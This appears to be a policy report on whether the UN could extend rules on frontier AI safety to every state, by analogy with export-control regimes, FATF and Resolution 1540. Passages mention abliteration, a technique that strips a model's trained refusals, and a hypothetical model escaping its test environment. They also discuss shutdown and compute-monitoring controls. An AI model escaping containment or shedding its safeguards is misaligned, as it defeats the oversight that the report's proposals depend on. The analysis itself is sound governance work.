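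The United States gained more legal access to ships through separate agreements, starting in 2004 with Liberia and Panama, where a large share of the world's merchant ships are registered. Each country agreed to answer within two hours when the United States asks to board one of its ships.

Any state can endorse the principles of the Proliferation Security Initiative, and NTI counts 111 that have. Twenty-one of them plan exercises and coordinate the initiative's work, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*. China is not on the initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024).

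The large number of endorsements is weak evidence of how many governments would actually stop a ship. Endorsing requires almost nothing of a government, and outsiders cannot count the intercepted shipments because governments keep most operations secret.

Universal bodies later adopted some rules on boarding. In 2005 a conference at the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, adopted a protocol that makes it a crime to transport weapons of mass destruction by sea and sets out how states can board a suspect ship. In 2009 the Security Council called on states to inspect suspicious ships on the high seas for goods banned under the North Korea sanctions. Both texts require the flag state's consent, a condition China could accept.

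### The complaint about peaceful technology

States outside the groups argue that export controls deny them technology for medicine, energy and industry. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment for peaceful nuclear energy, and the chemical and biological conventions contain similar promises. Non-Aligned members of the treaty want control arrangements that all states can join and help negotiate.

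China took this complaint to the General Assembly in 2021. That year's Resolution 76/234, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, notes "with concern" that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries persist. It urges states not to maintain restrictions that conflict with their obligations and asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Its preamble repeats the Non-Aligned demand for open arrangements almost word for word.

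The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft by 75 votes to 55, with 43 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 61 Texts*. Switzerland voted against it because it challenged the legitimacy of the groups. Brazil, which belongs to two of them, abstained because the text left out other countries' proposals for more balance. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. China won clearly, but only about 40 per cent of UN members voted yes.

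The Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution in December 2022. Yicai, a Chinese business news service, reports in *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) that the committee approved the fourth Chinese text in the series at the end of October 2026.

In its 2022 reply to the Secretary-General, China said that exporters, importers and users should settle control lists together. It suggested an expert group or working group in the Assembly, and asked governments to consider a new universal regime that could discuss lists for every state. It also accused unnamed countries of trying to turn the supplier groups into a new COCOM. Egypt complained that the groups were secretive and that governments had created them outside the UN's negotiating bodies.

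Much of the harm described in the replies comes from national policies that the groups never agreed on. Cuba estimated that the American embargo cost its health sector $198.3 million between April and December 2020. China's examples, which included semiconductors and artificial intelligence, also mainly fit measures the United States took on its own. Opening the supplier groups to every state would not end the embargo or those measures.

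The suppliers replied that the problem did not exist. The United States said that export controls apply to at most 1 per cent of world trade and that the refusal rate for licence applications had stayed in single digits for decades. Australia said there was no evidence that cooperation in the groups had ever stopped an export for peaceful purposes. It added that importers benefit because exporters are more willing to sell sensitive goods when somebody has checked the buyer.

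The American figures show that the groups do not obstruct trade in general, but they cannot rule out harm to legitimate laboratories because they leave out sales that a company abandoned without applying for a licence. Australia's claim is hard to check, since the refusal notices are secret and an importer may never learn why a sale failed. Independent access to a sample of old refusals would help settle the dispute.

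Australia was also open to a larger UN role in helping countries build their own export controls, modelled on the Security Council's committees on resolutions 1540 and 1718. Unlike China's proposal, this would help importers enforce the suppliers' rules without giving them a say in what those rules were.

### Wassenaar since 2022

Russia and Ukraine both belong to the missile group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the invasion of February 2022 severely disrupted all three, according to SIPRI. Although Wassenaar had only 42 members, its consensus rule let Russia block several additions to the control lists. Russia has also been holding up new members. Montenegro's government complained that Russia was keeping it out although it met the conditions, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*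 (2025).

Russia's vetoes also affected the European Union, whose common control list normally contains only items that the supplier groups have agreed on. According to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024), EU ministers supported work in May 2024 on a way to add items that Russia was blocking. Britain had already put its own new controls on quantum computers and chip technology in April. The United States followed in September and dropped the licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent controls.

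On 8 September 2025 the European Commission added quantum technology, chip-making equipment and advanced computing circuits to the EU export-control list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The Financial Times, as cited in Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025), reported that this was the first time since Russia's invasion of Ukraine that the Commission had acted without international consensus.

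Wassenaar still works to some extent. Its members met in Vienna in December 2025, and the chair announced that they had "updated and improved" the lists. SIPRI calls that year's changes incremental. According to WorldECR (2024), American and European officials had discussed continuing without Russia, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". But Russia could block its own expulsion, so the others would have to set up a new arrangement.

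The parallel controls get around the veto, but they bring back the uneven licensing that the Australia Group was founded to fix. If a machine needs an export licence in the Netherlands, a buyer can order it from a country that is waiting for Wassenaar and doesn't require one. The new controls also give China more reason to complain, because even fewer governments wrote them.

The Australia Group also decides by consensus but has had much less trouble agreeing. It reports that its 2026 meeting updated its lists and discussed concerns about weapons activity in several countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Russia is not a member, and the group could hardly have held that discussion if it were. Both groups have 42 member countries, so size does not explain why the other often cannot agree.

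### How non-members came to use the lists

*The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) says the group's lists have become "de facto international standards", although the UN has never ordered every state to use them. In August 1988 the Security Council called on all states to establish or strengthen controls on chemicals used for weapons, but it did not name a group or a list. Since 2004, the export-control duty in resolution 1540 has given every state a practical reason to copy a published list.

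The EU's list made the lists of all four supplier groups easier to copy, because it combines them in one document. Australia told the UN that many countries outside its group use the group's lists by adopting the EU's. Malaysia, where a factory had made centrifuge parts for Khan's network, modelled the control list under its 2010 export-control law on the EU's. EU law also applies the missile group's list in Cyprus, Estonia and Latvia, which are not members of that group.

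Other states adopted a group's rules to improve relations with its members or to show that they could be trusted. In 1992, after American sanctions over missile sales to Pakistan, China agreed to follow the missile group's guidelines. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Adherence*, a country that declares that it follows the group's guidelines shows suppliers that its controls are based on an established model. India applies such controls while it waits to be admitted to the group.

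Even in its complaint to the UN, China acknowledged that many countries, including itself, "valued and drew upon" the groups' lists. When other countries use the lists, the suppliers get much of what a UN endorsement would bring, without letting outsiders amend the text. But a country's copy of a list goes out of date unless the country keeps copying the changes.

Since 2025 the EU list has also contained items that Wassenaar never approved. A government in Asia or Africa that copies the current list therefore adopts controls that Russia vetoed.

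## Frontier AI commitments that could be put to the United Nations

In 2006 the Security Council could cite the supplier groups' lists by document number and ban every state from selling the listed goods to North Korea. Nobody has written a document on frontier AI that the Council could use in the same way. Since 2023 governments and companies have published a few declarations and voluntary commitments, and companies made most of the promises in them.

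### Hiroshima, Seoul and New Delhi

The G7 leaders issued the Hiroshima code on 30 October 2023. It lists eleven actions for organizations that develop advanced AI, including testing models before and after release, publishing what the models can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nearly all the work falls on developers rather than governments, and compliance is voluntary.

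In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire based on the code. Developers fill it in and the OECD publishes their answers. About twenty organizations had replied by that April. Nobody visits developers to check their answers, so the system is closer to the state reports under resolution 1540 than to FATF's evaluations.

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Most were American, but Zhipu AI of China also signed. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. In it, the company had to state at what point a model's risks would become intolerable and how it would keep them below that point. If it could not do so, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

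No later text contains a more demanding promise than the one in the Seoul commitments, but each company chooses its own thresholds and could comply by setting them very high. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among those that published frameworks. Others missed the deadline and faced no penalty. The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments now serve mainly as background, and the Paris Call of November 2026 cites both as groundwork.

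In New Delhi in February 2026, companies agreed to share aggregated data on how people use AI, and to test their models better in more languages and local settings. These commitments are useful to countries that buy models instead of building them, but they have little to do with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

On 17 June 2026, G7 leaders met the heads of AI companies in Évian, France. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the November meeting in Paris continued those talks.

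### Three texts from the autumn of 2026

Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. It asks companies for independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment. It asks governments and regional organizations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

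These are all requests, so a leader who endorses the Call does not promise to do anything at home, which probably made it easier to sign. The Call launched with 22 endorsements, from the leaders of twenty states and the president of the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The Hindustan Times (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list.

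The newspaper describes the proposed institution as one "under the UN framework". The leaders themselves ask UN members to explore an institution but do not place it inside the UN, so a small group of states could build it and still claim to have answered the Call.

Eight days later, at the White House, President Trump and the heads of six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on AI safety. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* calls it a voluntary code of conduct, and it has no legal force. The external auditor is its most useful feature. FATF and Kimberley send reviewers from other governments, while this accord relies on audits of private companies within one country.

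The Paris Call followed on 9 November. President Macron had gathered about fifty people, in Paris and by video, including heads of government, company executives and researchers. The Élysée published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

Some of its promises are fairly concrete:

- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.
- Developers will build in ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use.
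- Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation.
- Signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.

Other clauses are much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a qualification that ABC Color's summary omits. Signatories will explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help. Developers acknowledge the danger of abliteration, a technique that removes a model's trained refusals, but do not promise any particular step against it.

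The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized. This is a little like the law of the sea's reference to generally accepted standards, except that each country chooses its own. The commitment therefore requires nothing of companies where a country has no standard.

The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call has no enforcement power, and Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair, because two companies could honour the Call while disagreeing about which models are too dangerous to release.

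The reported number of signatories varies by date and source. On 10 November Stanciuc reported six states and ten companies. The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the same day, has nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It has nine companies, one fewer than Stanciuc reported, because it omits Sakana AI. On 23 November Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Macron was counting people, so the 18 leaders may represent fewer than 18 states, since one country can supply both a president and a prime minister.

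The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States had not signed by 10 November. Neither had China, Google or Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call.

### The texts compared

| Text | Drafter | Who has to act | Precision | Verification | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | G7 governments | Developers | Eleven broad actions | Developers' own reports, published by the OECD since 2025 | US in, China out |
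| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | British and South Korean governments with companies | Signatory companies | Firm duty to publish a framework; each company sets its thresholds | None beyond publication | Companies from both; neither government bound |
| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | Indian government with companies | Signatory companies | Two narrow aims, on usage data and language testing | Left to the companies | American companies; neither government bound |
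| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Finland and Norway | Companies, governments and UN members, by request | Clear aims, no thresholds | Proposes an institution to enable it | Both out |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | White House with six companies | The six companies | Names the controls each company needs | External auditor | US in, China out |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | France, with governments and companies | Mainly developers; some duties for governments | Mixed; several clauses heavily qualified | Independent evaluators where "appropriate" | Both out on 10 November |

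China's government has not signed any of the six commitments. It might have joined three of them as a government, one written by the G7 and two that came from Europeans. The American government has backed only the code it helped write under President Biden and an accord with American companies.

### What the General Assembly has adopted

Universal bodies have so far produced principles and forums for discussion. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first on AI. The United States proposed the draft, which passed by consensus, China News Service reported. The resolution covers only non-military AI and calls on states to stop using systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law, but it lets each government judge which systems those are. That July the Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by China, with the support of 140 countries, on helping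 developing countries gain access to AI, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026).

In August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, again without a vote. It created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of forty experts who serve in a personal capacity, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every state. The panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. But when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States and one other state voted no.

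The first Global Dialogue took place in July 2026. Few states had a say in the Hiroshima and Seoul texts, and Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in the Dialogue had never been part of any discussion on AI. He summarized the panel's first report as finding that "AI guardrails are trailing capabilities", as quoted in Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*.

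On 25 November 2026 the Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Vedomosti gives 42 abstentions, but the UN's own figure is safer. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and warns against a handful of companies and states monopolizing the technology. The Russian news site Nakanune reported that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it and that Brazil, China, Egypt and India voted for it. The United States and the European Union objected. The full Assembly is due to vote in December.

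A text that about two fifths of UN members supported is a weak basis for a universal rule. Some governments probably opposed it because Russia sponsored it, since many avoid voting for anything Russia proposes while the war in Ukraine continues. But the vote shows that UN members no longer agree on every text about the UN's role in AI as easily as they did in 2024.

### Bridgetown and the request for a framework

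At the Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown.

Guterres called on UN members to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply it. He wanted governments to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

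A year is a short time for that list. According to Mediafax, the organizers intended the summit to produce principles and methods that countries could adapt, not a treaty or binding rules. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press for the framework. Guterres said he would recommend that his successor give close attention to controlling AI.

The next day, Guterres repeated the request to the Security Council, which had held its own meeting on AI two months earlier, on 23 September. He asked for "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and shared methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Neither Guterres nor the summit specified what those baselines should be.

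The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is mostly about money and capacity. It urges governments, companies, lenders and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, and participants proposed regional pools of computer chips. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that high-income countries have roughly 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. By then the UN was supporting 27 centres for AI training and research, and Guterres had proposed a global fund, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

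Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said yes, and that it should be a condition of sale. None of the six texts includes this idea. The Paris Call gives developers the job of shutting down their own models, but Mottley wants a buyer to be able to stop using a model whether or not the developer agrees.

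### The G20 and the great powers

The next large meeting is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026 (*US is not inviting IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit*, 2026). The United States chairs the summit, and AI is one of its three main themes (NDTV Profit, *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*). A White House official said in September that Washington would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). That position is close to the opposite of the one in the Call for Control.

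In early September, the G20's technology ministers met in North Carolina and agreed on a statement covering AI, research, intellectual property and supply chains (*G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology*, 2026). Britain takes over the chair in 2027 and wants to put AI at the forefront of the agenda. A G20 text on frontier safety that the UN could endorse therefore looks more likely next year than this December.

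On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). That agreement is too general to give drafters any wording to copy.

### The vote on AI in nuclear command

A much more specific principle, that humans should stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, has also run into trouble at the UN. Britain, France and the United States declared in 2022 that they would follow it, and President Biden and President Xi affirmed it in November 2024.

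In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command systems. It urges states with nuclear weapons to publish policies affirming that these systems will remain under human control. More than a hundred states voted in favour and fewer than ten against, but the opponents included the United States and Russia.

A government that votes no may still support the principle. A nuclear power may be willing to state its own policy but object to a request from an Assembly in which most members have no such weapons, or it may dislike other wording in the text. Even so, these governments opposed a resolution that was not legally binding. A binding version would presumably face stronger resistance, and either the United States or Russia could veto it in the Security Council.

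Other nuclear powers still state the principle in public. India told the Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

### Which clauses could bind every state

Most of the clauses would need rewriting first, because they describe what companies should do. The Security Council solved a similar problem in resolution 1540 by ordering states to pass laws that bind non-state actors. An AI version might say that all states shall require developers on their territory to take a particular action. A state with no frontier developer would then pass a law that applied to nobody at the time.

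The law would also have to specify which models it covers. None of the six texts sets a numerical threshold. The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so the duty would cover a different set of models every year. The European Union's AI Act instead presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A UN text could use such a threshold, but somebody would have to keep updating it, as the North Korea committee updates its lists.

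Assuming that problem is solved, the Paris Call's shutdown clause is definite enough. A developer either can or cannot stop the models it runs, and a regulator can ask for a demonstration. The words "within their control" limit the clause, because a company that has released a model's weights cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. It would still cover a lot, since it would apply to the models that companies run themselves.

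The whistleblower clause is also definite enough, and it is the only one the Paris signatories already address to governments in a form a parliament could enact. A state can create a confidential channel and ban retaliation without technical expertise. "Systemic risk" is vague, but a judge could apply "reasonable grounds", as courts do under other whistleblower laws.

Disclosure comes close. Every text since Hiroshima calls in some form for openness about risks, except the New Delhi commitments and the White House accord. The OECD's questionnaire already provides standard questions for developers, and a UN resolution could require states to make developers answer them. The resolution would have to specify an edition of the questionnaire, or the OECD could change every state's duty by rewriting a question. The duty would be easy to meet on paper, because developers could publish false answers.

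Incident reporting would be the most valuable duty for states that have no AI companies of their own, but it isn't ready. The Paris signatories only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations give states 24 hours to report an event that may become an international health emergency, and an annex lists the questions for deciding whether an event qualifies. Frontier AI has no equivalent list, so someone would first have to settle, for example, whether a model that escapes a test environment but causes no damage counts as a serious incident.

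Independent testing before release is less ready to become a binding rule. The Call for Control asks for mandatory testing, but in Paris the developers accepted it only where appropriate. A state ordered to require "independent evaluation" would also need to know which tests to require, how much access to give evaluators and what result should stop a release. If the Council left those choices to each government, it would repeat the problem with "appropriate effective laws", and few governments have anyone who could run the tests.

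The Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks are intolerable cannot become a general duty until governments agree on which risks are intolerable. The principle of human control over nuclear weapons is already clear enough, but it concerns only the nine states with nuclear weapons, and some of them have voted against the General Assembly's version of it.

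## The argument for the UN route for frontier AI, tested premise by premise

The comparison between AI rules and FATF goes back to 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four kinds of institution that governments might want. One of them, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A footnote lists FATF, the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization as comparable bodies. Later that year, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager, who also co-wrote the first paper, and others, developed the idea by proposing an organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Certified countries would then refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries.

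In October 2026 a former OECD chief of staff wrote in IPS Journal that governments know how to move quickly when they want to. The article cites the founding of FATF as an example and calls for an international AI body built around what it needs to do.

These writers mostly borrow FATF's design, while the UN part of the argument comes from people who want the Security Council involved. *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI, told the Council on 23 September 2026 that countries should work through it to set safeguards. The combined argument is that a small group that understands the technology should write the rules and the UN should extend them to every country, as it did with rules on terrorist financing and weapons of mass destruction.

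For this to work, six things have to be true:

1. The duty resembles those that the Council has managed to impose before.
2. No permanent member vetoes it.
3. States are able to carry it out.
4. Somebody can check compliance and make failure costly.
5. Somebody can revise the text in time.
6. The side effects are tolerable.

### Whom the duty would fall on

Resolutions 1373 and 1540 target terrorists and smugglers, whom all five permanent members wanted to stop. But frontier developers are lawful companies, mostly in the United States and China, and each government wants its own companies to succeed. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he would not "stifle growth" and presented AI as a race with China, as MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reported.

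Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor also fits AI developers poorly. A company that trains a model under a government licence or defence contract could claim to act under a state's lawful authority, which would put it outside the definition. The definition fits a terrorist group using someone else's model much better.

Supporters of the UN route can fairly reply that FATF's rules imposed costs on the largest banks in New York and London, and the G7 governments adopted them anyway, partly because their competitors' banks would face the same costs. Governments can regulate their own leading companies if rival companies have to follow the same rule. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Council that the race between AI companies is a choice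 and that they could slow down.

The G7 governments that started FATF were allies that trusted one another to enforce its rules at home, and they started it without the UN. The United States and China don't have that trust, so FATF's early history is a weak precedent for a Council order on AI.

### What the permanent members said

Before this autumn, the Council had debated AI several times and issued statements, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026). The September meeting was its first on the safety risks of increasingly capable models. France, which convened it, argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical knowledge easier to obtain. The Center's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains that this would bring AI within the Council's remit.

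Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", using the Trump administration's new name for AI. He told the Council to focus on sharing best practices, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

Russia's deputy representative said each state should set its own controls and any dialogue must be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, Xinhua reported. The Russian mission warned that the Western countries on the Council might impose a self-serving approach on everyone else, at the expense of specialized forums open to all states, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI.

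The position of China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was more mixed. He wanted technology giants to "subject themselves to regulation by law", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. In November he told the Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology, the Egyptian news site El Balad reported. But he objected to exclusive "small circles" that split technical standards, as etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026) reports, so he would probably be wary of a text that the G7 drafted alone.

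Britain and France were the most favourable. The French foreign minister urged states to write rules together within the UN. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, called for rigorous testing and "a single set of global principles and standards", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But Britain's plans for its G20 presidency suggest that it would start with a small group of states.

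The ambassador of Liberia, an elected member, said that technology affecting war and sovereignty was "squarely within the purview of the Council" (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). But when Slovenia initiated a joint statement on AI in December 2025, only France, Denmark and Greece supported it (Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*).

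The American position leaves a small opening for a resolution like 1540, which orders states to legislate and creates no global regulator. Kratsios said that Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans and told other governments, "You should do the same for your people." But he also said that dialogue "in this forum and in others" must not drift towards global governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. It is hard to see how a binding order from that forum would satisfy him.

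American policy can change, however. In 2024 the American secretary of state chaired a Council meeting on AI. Less than a year later the United States was rejecting "centralized control", according to the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*. The permanent members only have to refrain from voting against a resolution on the day of the vote. For now, though, a general rule on frontier developers would almost certainly fail.

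### Which states could comply

Most states could easily comply with a rule on frontier developers, because they have no such developers. They would still have to regulate misuse by people on their territory, which rich countries are much better able to do than poor ones.

UN figures reported by Mediafax show only six AI incident-response teams in low-income countries, against about 500 in rich countries. There are about 25 low-income countries, so at least three quarters of them have no team. Evaluators do a different job, working out what a model can do before anyone is harmed, and poor countries probably have even fewer of them.

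A universal rule would not require every state to have its own testing laboratory. Under the civil aviation treaty, states accept one another's airworthiness certificates if the issuing state meets the minimum international standards. A small state could similarly accept a British or Japanese evaluation of a model. IPS Journal suggests "functional equivalence", a principle from the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention that lets countries use different laws if the results are comparable.

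Recognition makes compliance cheaper, but it would also let a few rich states decide for everyone else which models are safe. This would create a political problem for governments that already object to rules written elsewhere.

### What could do the work of correspondent banking

Chips, cloud computing and access to markets might give AI rules the force that correspondent accounts give FATF's listings.

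*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why many proposals start with computing power. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that others can detect, sellers can withhold advanced chips, and regulators can count the operations a chip performs. Haydn Belfield, for example, has proposed an agreement on chips modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

But a chip keeps working after delivery, so the seller loses most of its leverage at the sale. A chip that metered its own use would give some of that leverage back. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. Meanwhile, the concentration of chip manufacturing in a few places, which makes such controls possible, is declining.

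Cloud computing resembles correspondent banking more closely, because the provider can close an account at any time. Providers already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use, but researchers have not systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. A customer can also split a job between several providers, and a developer with its own data centre does not need a cloud provider.

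Governments can also keep a model off their market. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can have a general-purpose model withdrawn from sale. This works on foreign companies without their home government's consent, as long as they want European customers. It does little about a model that a company uses only internally or whose weights anyone can download.

The bigger difficulty is that American companies design most advanced chips and run the largest clouds. The US government is therefore best placed to apply the pressure, but many of the developers that most need checking are American. The same tools would put heavy pressure on Kenya but almost none on the United States. FATF has a milder version of this problem, since it criticized American company-ownership rules but did not grey-list the country.

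Verification is also at an early stage. Ansari finds that the EU's law, the reporting rule that the United States revoked in 2025 and Britain's voluntary system all rely on developers' own figures for computing power. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring "across major geopolitical divides" to be highly difficult, though they thought the major powers might share an interest in safe systems.

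### Keeping the text current

The computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months. Some researchers already want to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 operations to 10^26.

If the Security Council had set a computing threshold in 2016, the year its nuclear control lists date from, and left it unchanged for nine years, the computing used in frontier training runs would have grown about 260,000 times, assuming it roughly quadrupled every year.

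A fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A dangerous ability that once required an enormous training run can therefore appear in a model small enough to fall below the threshold.

The Council could write only the goals into the resolution and let a committee maintain the technical details, as it did for North Korea, but a single member can hold up such a committee. A dynamic reference to a standard that outside experts revise would be faster, but governments would not control the revisions. Of these options, a resolution that orders states to reach a goal and sets no numbers would stay current longest, but it would bring back the arguments over which laws count as "appropriate".

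### Who would lose access to computing

Identity checks on cloud customers are modelled on the rules that made banks wary of small clients. A cloud provider that earns $200 a month from a university in Malawi, and could pay a large fine if one customer turned out to be a terrorist, has the same reason as a bank to close the account. Poor countries have few data centres, so their researchers would find it hard to replace the service.

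Computing rules could spare small customers in a way that banking rules did not. A terrorist attack can cost very little, so even small payments can be suspicious, but nobody can train a frontier model on a small account. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which providers would count a customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and respond as the total approached a legal threshold. The university in Malawi would stay far below that threshold.

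The exemption helps with training but not with misuse of a finished model, because asking a model about a pathogen takes almost no computing. Safeguards against misuse have to apply to the questions themselves, and they can obstruct legitimate users. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that his company had relied on a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools were more restricted.

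Governments could also abuse a vague duty. In November Guterres told the Council that AI-driven falsehoods weaken trust in institutions and political processes, Xinhua reported. He may well be right, but a binding order to suppress them would help governments that jail critics. Such governments exploited an undefined word in Resolution 1373, so any AI resolution should define what it forbids.

### A draft resolution on biological weapons

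Amodei told the Council that countries should start with narrow agreements that all of them can support, and gave a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as an example, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A resolution modelled on 1540 might read as follows:

A Security Council resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter could affirm that biological weapons in the hands of non-State actors threaten international peace and security. It would require all States to make it a serious crime for a non-State actor knowingly to use an AI system to develop or obtain a biological weapon, or to help someone else do so. States would also have to require anyone who supplies an AI system able to give substantial help with such a weapon to maintain effective safeguards against that use. The safeguards requirement would lapse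 after three years unless the Council renewed it. The resolution would define "biological weapon" as anything that Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits, and would require States to respect human rights law and protect peaceful research when they apply it. It would also call on States to report on their laws within a year and invite those with the means to assist the others.

Paragraph 1 meets most of the conditions, largely because it changes little. Resolution 1540 already requires every state to prohibit non-state actors from developing biological weapons by any means, so designing a pathogen as a weapon with an AI model is the same offence as designing one with a textbook. Still, many states had no specific ban on possessing such weapons in 2016, and a new resolution would give them a reason to pass one. Any parliament can copy the offence into its own law, and it will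 not go out of date as models improve. The word "knowingly" protects a biologist whose student misuses her work. Compliance is harder to check, because a person who runs a model on their own computer may leave no record for the police to find.

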